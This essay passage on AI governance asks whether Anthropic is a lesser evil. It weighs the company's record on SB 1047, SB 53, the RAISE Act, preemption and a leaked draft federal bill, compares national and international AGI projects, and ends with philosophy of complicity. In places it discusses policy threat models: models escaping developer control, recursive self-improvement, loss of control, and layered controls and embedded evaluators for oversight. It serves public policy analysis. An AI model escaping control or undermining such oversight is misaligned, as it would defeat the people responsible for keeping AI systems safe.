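A law would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, which couldn't rewrite it the way it can rewrite its own promises. The company's record on legislation is therefore a good test of the lesser-evil argument. A developer that builds dangerous AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome rules that restrain everyone, since they remove its reason for racing. In Gan's model, a common rule also lowers the risk far more than one lab's restraint does. A developer that resists a common rule must doubt the danger, distrust the particular rule, or have some other reason for building.

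### What passing would take

A company gives up nothing by endorsing a law that is going to pass anyway or that requires only what the company already does. Support is better evidence of caution when it comes before the vote, when the law would cost the company money or slow it down, and when the company hasn't first persuaded lawmakers to weaken it.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or managing its image. If 95 percent of sincere developers and 70 percent of image-conscious ones would back a rule that places a light burden on them, an endorsement raises the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 58 percent. If 80 percent of sincere developers and 20 percent of image-conscious ones would back a rule that places a heavy burden on them, an endorsement raises it to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but most of AI companies' endorsements so far have been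 for rules that place a light burden on them.

A company can oppose a particular bill and still pass the test, because the bill may target the wrong danger, let officials punish companies they dislike, or replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds a reason drawn from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the minor ones can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. Legislatures can't revise a law as quickly as a company can revise its own policy. The objection is reasonable, and outsiders can judge whether a company means it by whether the company proposes an alternative at least as strong and still supports it when lawmakers take it up.

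### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt to impose binding rules on frontier developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. The original version let the state's attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred.

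In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused rather than penalise them for precautions that officials thought inadequate. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, and it asked legislators to drop the new agency that would have overseen the rules. Legislators made many of these changes in August. They dropped the agency and let the attorney general seek penalties only after a disaster or when one was imminent.

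Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. He did not ask the governor to sign it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, with OpenAI arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that the federal government should set the rules. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers signed a letter supporting it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and might give the public a false sense of security.

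Anthropic did better than its three rivals, but it didn't clearly pass. It accepted a law that would have burdened it, but only after getting lawmakers to weaken it, and its support was lukewarm. Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about the bill. The change to enforcement is the hardest part to reconcile with Anthropic's view of the danger. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company from causing an expensive accident, but nobody could sue after an AI system killed everyone. Anthropic argued that officials in 2024 didn't know which precautions worked, so companies needed an incentive to find out.

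### Transparency laws and attempts to override them

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but no official can stop a release. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, a few days before the final vote in the legislature. The endorsement was early, but the bill would change little for Anthropic, which already published such a framework and would mainly lose the option to stop.

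In August, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that joined federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. Google largely left the argument to trade groups, which opposed the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is weaker. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Clark said at the time that Anthropic had taken no position, and he complained of vague definitions and large fines for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Amodei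 lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but that description fits the final version better than the one the legislature passed in June.

The companies divided more sharply over whether Congress should override, or "preempt", state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House that spring for federal preemption, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt the ban. Amodei criticized the plan in the New York Times, partly because it offered no federal rules in return, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. This is Anthropic's clearest success in the test so far, because it opposed its rivals before the vote even though the measure would have spared it regulation too.

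OpenAI's position has shifted since. According to ControlAI, OpenAI pushed for preemption throughout 2025, then endorsed Illinois legislation in spring 2026, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, the transparency bill SB 315. More recently, Anthropic has been at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, a heavier and more regular burden than anything in SB 53.

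The two sides have also spent money on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns for one national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Political spending is better evidence than an essay because it makes enemies, although a company can also spend to get rules that suit it.

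### The proposals of summer 2026

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, its June post on recursive self-improvement, that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Within about a week, Altman and a colleague at OpenAI published a similar post saying that an international organisation should make it possible to slow development when needed. ControlAI is right that neither company asked anyone to pause.

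Amodei's June essay was more concrete. He argued that transparency laws were the most that could be achieved while the risks were still speculative, and that the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview had ended that period. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a threshold of computing power would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that accompanied the essay, said Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

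The June proposal was a more serious commitment than support for SB 53, because a power to block releases would constrain Anthropic more. But it would regulate individual models, not the speed of the whole field. Amodei wrote that tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that he didn't want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

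Many employees wanted to go further. By the end of July, more than 1,100 company staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, that month's letter requesting tools to slow automated AI development. Amodei echoed its title in those of his next two essays. The letter placed little burden on the companies, because it requested the ability to slow down without committing them to use it.

In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with an employee's access, much as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step alone and asked governments to impose it on its rivals. The second step needs governments'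 help because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The idea of evaluators inside the companies quickly found support in Congress. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called it one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring it of every company. This looks like an example of how a careful developer that tries something first can make it easier for legislators to require it of everyone.

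### The bill that leaked

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the framework Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was weaker in several respects than the framework had sounded.

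Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, was not a ground for blocking a model, though the draft dealt with it elsewhere. The figures match those in SB 53, but California uses them to define the risks that companies must assess and report. They are much more restrictive as a condition for blocking a model, especially because the risk must also be imminent, which could allow a model that might escape control in a year's time.

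Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would have given no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by developers, so a developer could shop around for the least demanding one. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

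A month earlier, a coalition of safety and consumer groups had sent Senate leaders its minimum terms in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition called for binding standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and continued power for states to set stricter rules. Anthropic's draft plainly failed to meet the terms on standards and state powers, and its self-certified auditors met the audit requirement only weakly at best. Brad Carson, who runs ARI, also co-founded Public First, so Anthropic had been helping to fund political allies of a coalition whose minimum terms its own draft did not meet.

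After a recent, costly dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to fear a government that could block its products at will. Hashim accepts that this fear probably shaped the draft, and credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. But a law could also guard against abuse by letting the government block a model at once and giving the company a quick appeal. Anthropic instead chose to keep the model available during the legal dispute, which is the wrong default when the model could kill millions of people.

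After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. Amodei went further on 30 November. His five principles for legislation included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a general power to set the pace of frontier development. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. This reversed much of the draft's approach to state law in about six weeks. Critics can take this as proof that Anthropic changes its position only when someone catches it. Supporters can argue that most companies don't change theirs even under pressure, and that Anthropic's willingness to do so gives campaigners a reason to keep talking to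 it.

### Three bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, none of which had become law. The first draft of the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in June and would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July still aimed for uniform national rules, but Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill so it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who released an outline on 19 November, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

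The table sets them beside Anthropic's October draft, using the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws | Limits on the pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overridden for frontier AI | Some rules on automated research |
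| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | By order of a new regulator | Kept | No direct limit |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval before release | Kept | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Kept | Regulator can cap the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |

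SAFE is the closest to what Amodei asked for in November, because it includes both evaluators inside companies and limits on pace. It is also stricter, because the evaluators would work for the government and a regulator would choose the limits. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could also decide that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposes for new models is far too short.

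The comparison by Hashim and colleagues names no company as a supporter of any of the three bills, so the closest evidence of the companies' views is their general requests. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) examined recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found many proposals but few clear rules. Altman and Brockman have since called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", but a company could call for such standards and still lobby against every clause of SAFE. Amodei was more specific about China, and asked Congress for three named bills on chips. An equally specific endorsement of SAFE would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's position than its five principles are.

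### Self-serving rules and impossible conditions

Critics of Anthropic's lobbying accuse it of seeking rules that would favor it over start-ups or over large rivals, and they call both regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, alleged in October 2025 that the company was spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Nvidia had made a similar charge. Amodei answered that Anthropic supported exempting small companies, and SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those exemptions don't help large rivals that are behind. If a law slowed every frontier developer equally, the leader would stay in front. Karpf notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and was preparing to sell shares by telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

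Safety advocates made the opposite complaint about the October draft, saying it protected Anthropic from the government. The two complaints could both be true if Anthropic wanted rules strict enough to burden others but loose enough not to burden itself. But the draft's text supports the safety advocates' complaint, whereas there is little evidence that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors.

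The other main criticism is that Anthropic sets conditions for slowing down that nobody can meet. It favours global coordination, but only if everyone can verify it, and Amodei wants to keep denying advanced chips to China while asking for China's cooperation. ControlAI argues that such statements are deliberately vague, so that worried employees will think the company shares their concern and investors will think it will keep moving fast. In June it predicted that Amodei might oppose a pause less vocally and that the companies' conduct would barely change. Instead, Amodei rejected a pause outright in his November essay, though he also announced a delay to a training run, which is a small but real change in conduct. ControlAI read the June post accurately, but its broader theory has done only moderately well.

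Anthropic usually replies that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful rivals. That may be a reason not to stop, but it doesn't justify a weak federal law, because a federal law would bind OpenAI, Google and Meta too. It would leave out only foreign competitors, chiefly Chinese ones. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, so on his view Anthropic can support strict American rules without waiting for China to adopt similar ones.

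### Conduct that would separate the two readings

If Anthropic builds frontier AI mainly because others would, it should back SAFE or an equally strong bill by name before the vote, and let others limit how fast it develops AI. If its proposals are mainly a way to manage its reputation, it will probably praise the bill's aims but ask for changes that make it harder to use, such as a higher threshold of harm or a court hearing before any block.

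The bill's timetable is an unusually clear test of a company's support for binding regulation. Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. According to Hashim, Clark thinks AI systems might achieve full recursive self-improvement next year. A company that believes this and wants to prevent it should ask Congress to bring the limits on pace into force at once. Silence about the delay would be hard to explain, and a request for a longer one would be strong evidence that the company doesn't believe the forecast or doesn't want to prevent the outcome.

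Failure in Washington would also test Anthropic's support for regulation. If SAFE stalled or President Trump refused to sign it, Anthropic would have to decide whether to support demanding laws in individual states. If talks with China broke down, it would have to decide whether to keep supporting limits on American companies alone. Its June framework allows for state action, but Anthropic would face the most pressure to abandon both positions when the race was closest.

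The same standard applies to the other three companies. If they fought SAFE while Anthropic campaigned for it, the claim that Anthropic is the lesser evil would be much stronger. If all four worked to weaken it, people who fear AI would have little political reason to prefer one to another.

Outsiders may struggle to see what companies ask for when they lobby. American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on but not the changes it requested, and the public learned about Anthropic's October draft only through a leak. Anthropic could fix this by publishing every amendment it requests, as it published its views on SB 1047 in 2024.

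## A government project as the lesser evil

Laws like those now before Congress would leave several companies racing under common rules. A government could go further and take over frontier development itself. That would reassure some people who distrust every company, because a government doesn't have to satisfy investors and can order its own laboratory to stop, although it is much less certain that it would.

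### Ways to centralise

The most drastic version is a national project modelled on the secret wartime Manhattan Project. The state would own the data centres, employ the researchers and decide who could use the models. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). Its goal was for America to reach AGI first, rather than to develop it more safely.

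Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a looser arrangement in *Situational Awareness* (2024). AI developers, cloud computing companies and the government would form a joint venture, and the companies would in effect work for the national security state. He expected this in 2027 or 2028. By early December 2026 the government was still relying on voluntary pledges.

An international laboratory would follow the model of CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. In 2023 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would do frontier work while a moratorium barred everyone else from it. CERN has no such monopoly. It also publishes its results, whereas an AI laboratory would have to guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who copied them would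 have the model.

| | National project | Merger under state control | International laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racers | One in the country, plus foreign rivals | One in the country, plus any firm left out and foreign rivals | One among the members, plus countries that stay out |
| Security | Protection by intelligence agencies | The same, but spread over several firms' sites and staff | Harder, because every member sends staff |
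| Oversight | The president and the few legislators cleared to know | The same, plus company boards with duties to shareholders | A council of member states |
| Who could stop it | The president | The president, within the terms of the contracts | The council, or a single member if each has a veto |

These arrangements reduce the number of competitors only if governments also forbid private frontier development. A national project that ran alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would add a competitor with more money than any of them.

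### What centralising could achieve

Developers should hurry less when fewer of them are competing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States may have a six-month lead over China. American developers can't use that lead to work on safety while they are racing each other, but a single American project could.

One of Gan's results gives some support to the idea of an international laboratory. If every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. A shared laboratory could have the same effect on its members without giving the discoveries to everyone else. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and governments would be tempted to do that too.

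Better security matters because a pause achieves little if a less careful rival can steal the model and continue. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could not keep out a determined foreign state. A government can vet staff, isolate buildings and hunt for spies. The Manhattan Project did all of this, but Klaus Fuchs and others still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949.

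Forethought, a research group, was undecided about whether a single project would be more secure in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024). A single project would have more resources and fewer systems to guard, but it might provoke bigger and earlier attacks. Governments could also help several companies defend themselves. Security is therefore a good argument for state help but a weaker one for state ownership.

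For an alignment pessimist, the best argument for a single government project is that its head would have the authority to pause a training run and could do so without losing to a domestic rival or breaking antitrust law. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead and use part of it to work on alignment, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He also wanted it to use the lead to negotiate an international safety regime.

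*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds several gaps in this plan. China would have to stand by while the United States pulled ahead. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with tolerable losses. American officials would also still have to want a safety regime once they were winning. Unlike a company, a state can sign a treaty, but it doesn't need its own laboratory to do so. Its control over chips and data centres already gives it leverage.

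### What could go wrong

A national project might start the race it was supposed to win. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China's public statements and behaviour don't clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. Public behaviour is limited evidence, because China would try to hide any secret project. But if China isn't racing yet, an American Manhattan Project would give it a strong reason to start.

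*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes a government project partly because it would invite sabotage. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A huge government computing site would be hard to hide and an obvious target.

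This sort of deterrence might appeal to a pessimist, since it would slow everyone down. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that cyberattacks probably wouldn't be enough, and that one nuclear power is unlikely to bomb another over research that looks harmless. A government might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Deterrence would then work only at the last moment, and only by bringing the two countries close to war.

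Forethought's essay leans against centralising development, mainly because doing so would concentrate power. Several companies can check one another, and customers and allied governments can switch suppliers. A single project close to the president would have no such competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the misuse of well-aligned AGI as a catastrophic risk in its own right, because whoever controlled it might be able to dominate everyone else.

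This objection is strongest if alignment succeeds, since a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't obey a dictator either. An alignment pessimist should therefore give it less weight than Forethought does. It still deserves some weight, because AI well short of superintelligence could help a government watch and coerce its citizens.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945. The present government has also been secretive about AI. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give officials early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) says he had cut the access period from 90 days to 30. A group led by the National Security Agency was to design the terms, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The White House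 had no plans to publish them, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Advocates asked for their release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A government that hides its rules for reviewing private developers' models would probably reveal even less about a model it built itself.

State ownership would not guarantee caution either. The Manhattan Project began because its scientists feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival country. Kaplan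 uses the same reasoning about companies to argue against a lone pause.

A state also needs people who understand the danger. In early 2025 the Trump administration's cuts to recently hired staff removed most of the federal employees working on AI, including some who worked on safety. A later government might rebuild that expertise or lose it again, so anyone who supports a national project has to trust the administrations that inherit it as well as the one that starts it.

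*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests rules to make the project cautious. The project's board would set limits on what automated researchers could do, oversight would tighten as AI sped up the research, and the project would seek international standards for verification. These rules are sensible, but the government could change them, just as Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, and if the project were classified, the public might never find out.

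MIRI's Barnett and Scher compared four futures in 2025: a halt made possible by an "Off Switch", an American national project, light regulation much like today's, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They thought only the halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. For the national project to end well, the United States would have to stay ahead, keep control of its AI, avoid a war and remain a democracy, and failure at any of these could be disastrous.

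### The Pentagon dispute as a test

Supporters of a state project assume that the state would be at least as careful as the company it replaced. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and most of it counts against this assumption.

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026, Amodei said publicly that he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them without human control. He also said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to drop its demands.

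The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from its contracts. It issued two versions of the designation under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the ruling still stood.

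Anthropic was clearly more cautious than the government about autonomous weapons. The government could reply that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a supplier has no right to overrule them. People who object to private companies imposing risks on the public should take that reply seriously. The Pentagon also has a directive requiring human judgement over the use of force, although it can rewrite the directive at any time.

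The dispute concerned how the military uses a finished model, so it is little evidence of how carefully a state would train one. On another matter, the state has wanted more caution than the companies did. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause, though they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards. Two days earlier the White House had said that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Officials seem quick to ask for restraint when government secrets are at stake, but they may be slower to do so when the danger is a model that escapes control, because that would slow down their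 own side.

The appeals court's reasoning is also a bad sign for a state project. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A pessimist wants developers to be able to hold a model back, and the government treated that ability as a threat. Anthropic could at least refuse in public and go to court, whereas researchers who resigned from a classified laboratory might not be allowed to explain why.

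### What the White House Accord and the US-China dialogue require

Instead of taking over frontier development, the Trump administration has asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

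- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but the vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

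On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

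The accord also lets companies go as fast as they like. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still push companies to work harder on safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. That would be a large improvement, but under a common rule on pace the risk would be about 4 percent.

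The agreement with China requires even less. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". These commitments set no limit on what either country may build and provide for no inspections. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

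Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The talks are still useful to people who want a halt, because a treaty would need officials on both sides who already know each other and have handled smaller problems together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail.

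### When to prefer a state project

A state project could be the better choice even if it were less careful than Anthropic, because it would also replace Anthropic's less careful rivals. In the moderate case of the earlier comparison, backing the careful company leaves an average risk of 25.5 percent if no halt happens. Suppose a state project replaced all the American companies and came first 85 percent of the time. The other 15 percent of the time, a foreign rival alarmed by the project would come first, with a 40 percent risk. The project would then lower the average risk if its own risk was below about 23 percent. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

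If alignment is very hard, the project's effect on the chance of a halt matters more than how careful it is. In the earlier figures, the overall risk was 87.0 percent for backing the careful company and 85.5 percent for opposing everyone, with a 10 percent chance of a halt in the second case. If the winner of the race would have a 94 percent risk under a state project, supporting the project would be less risky than backing the company with a chance of a halt above about 7.5 percent, and less risky than opposing everyone with a chance above about 9 percent. But if the project provoked China and cut the chance of a halt to 3 percent, the overall risk would be about 91 percent, higher than for either alternative.

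An alignment pessimist should therefore prefer a state project to a careful company only if the project replaces private frontier work and is a step towards a treaty. When it announced the project, the government would have to offer China limits that both sides could verify, rather than waiting until it had won. Somebody outside the project, such as a court or an independent commission with access to the evidence, would also need the power to stop the project.

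A project meant to win, like the one the commission recommended in 2024, meets none of these conditions. A careful company would then be the lesser evil, since its staff can speak more freely, outsiders can inspect some of its work, and it alarms foreign governments less than a military programme would. As of December 2026, the American government has not offered China any limits on development and has punished a supplier for asking for restrictions, so a pessimist has little reason to want it to take over now.

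Opposing both kinds of developer makes more sense as a halt becomes more likely, because either could then use up political support that a treaty needs. The same reasoning counts against the international laboratory, even though it looks like the safest of the three centralised options. The laboratory would end the race only if the United States and China agreed to close their own frontier projects and let inspectors confirm it. That is most of what a halt requires, so an alignment pessimist would then want them not to build the laboratory.

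## Complicity and moral responsibility

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate, has small children and poor health, and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably speed up the research. Someone who fears frontier AI and has an offer from Anthropic is in a similar position.

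A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, says George should accept because his family gains an income and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he objected even more to how easily the utilitarian reaches it. Utilitarianism treats George's opposition to weapons as one more preference to weigh, so he must abandon it whenever somebody else's plans make that useful. Williams called this an attack on integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and the commitments that make up their lives.

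The utilitarian is right that George can't ignore the people whom faster research might kill. But Williams is also right that George could refuse for reasons other than squeamishness, and that someone who will do anything to prevent a worse outcome can be controlled by whoever threatens one. Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting the other, and Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

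George does good by working slowly, which is easy to miss when applying his case to AI. An AI company hires the engineer it expects to achieve the most, so a worried engineer who is good at training large models speeds the work up. To imitate George, the engineer would have to work badly on purpose and deceive the employer. The lesser-evil argument fits an alignment researcher better, because a less worried replacement would probably do the safety work worse.

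Some people leave for reasons like Williams's. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, Gizmodo quoted him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He wanted work that let him keep his integrity. That reason doesn't depend on whether his departure made anyone safer, so it gives little guidance to colleagues whose values favor staying.

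### Taking part and contributing

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by the legal philosopher, describes two common assumptions about blame: that I am accountable for a harm only if my conduct affected whether it happened, and only if I could have controlled it. When a large group causes a harm, every member may truthfully say that neither condition applies to them. Kutz's best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of aircraft took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, but it seems absurd to conclude that no airman bore any responsibility.

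Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicity* that people who intentionally take part in a group's project are accountable for what the group does, even if they don't want the harm and regardless of how much difference they make individually. Kutz's opening examples include helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system, and owning stock in a company that does business in a country that jails dissidents.

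On this view, an engineer can't escape responsibility by pointing out that Anthropic would have finished the model anyway. But the principle alone doesn't determine how responsible each person is, because the designer of a training run and the technician who maintains the office network both take part.

In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) bases responsibility on authorisation instead. If people agree to act on one another's behalf towards a goal, each can be liable for what the others foreseeably do to reach it. In one of his cases, hundreds of criminals donate to a fund for hiring an assassin. The fund collects far more than the killing costs, so no single donation makes a difference, but every donor has authorised the murder.

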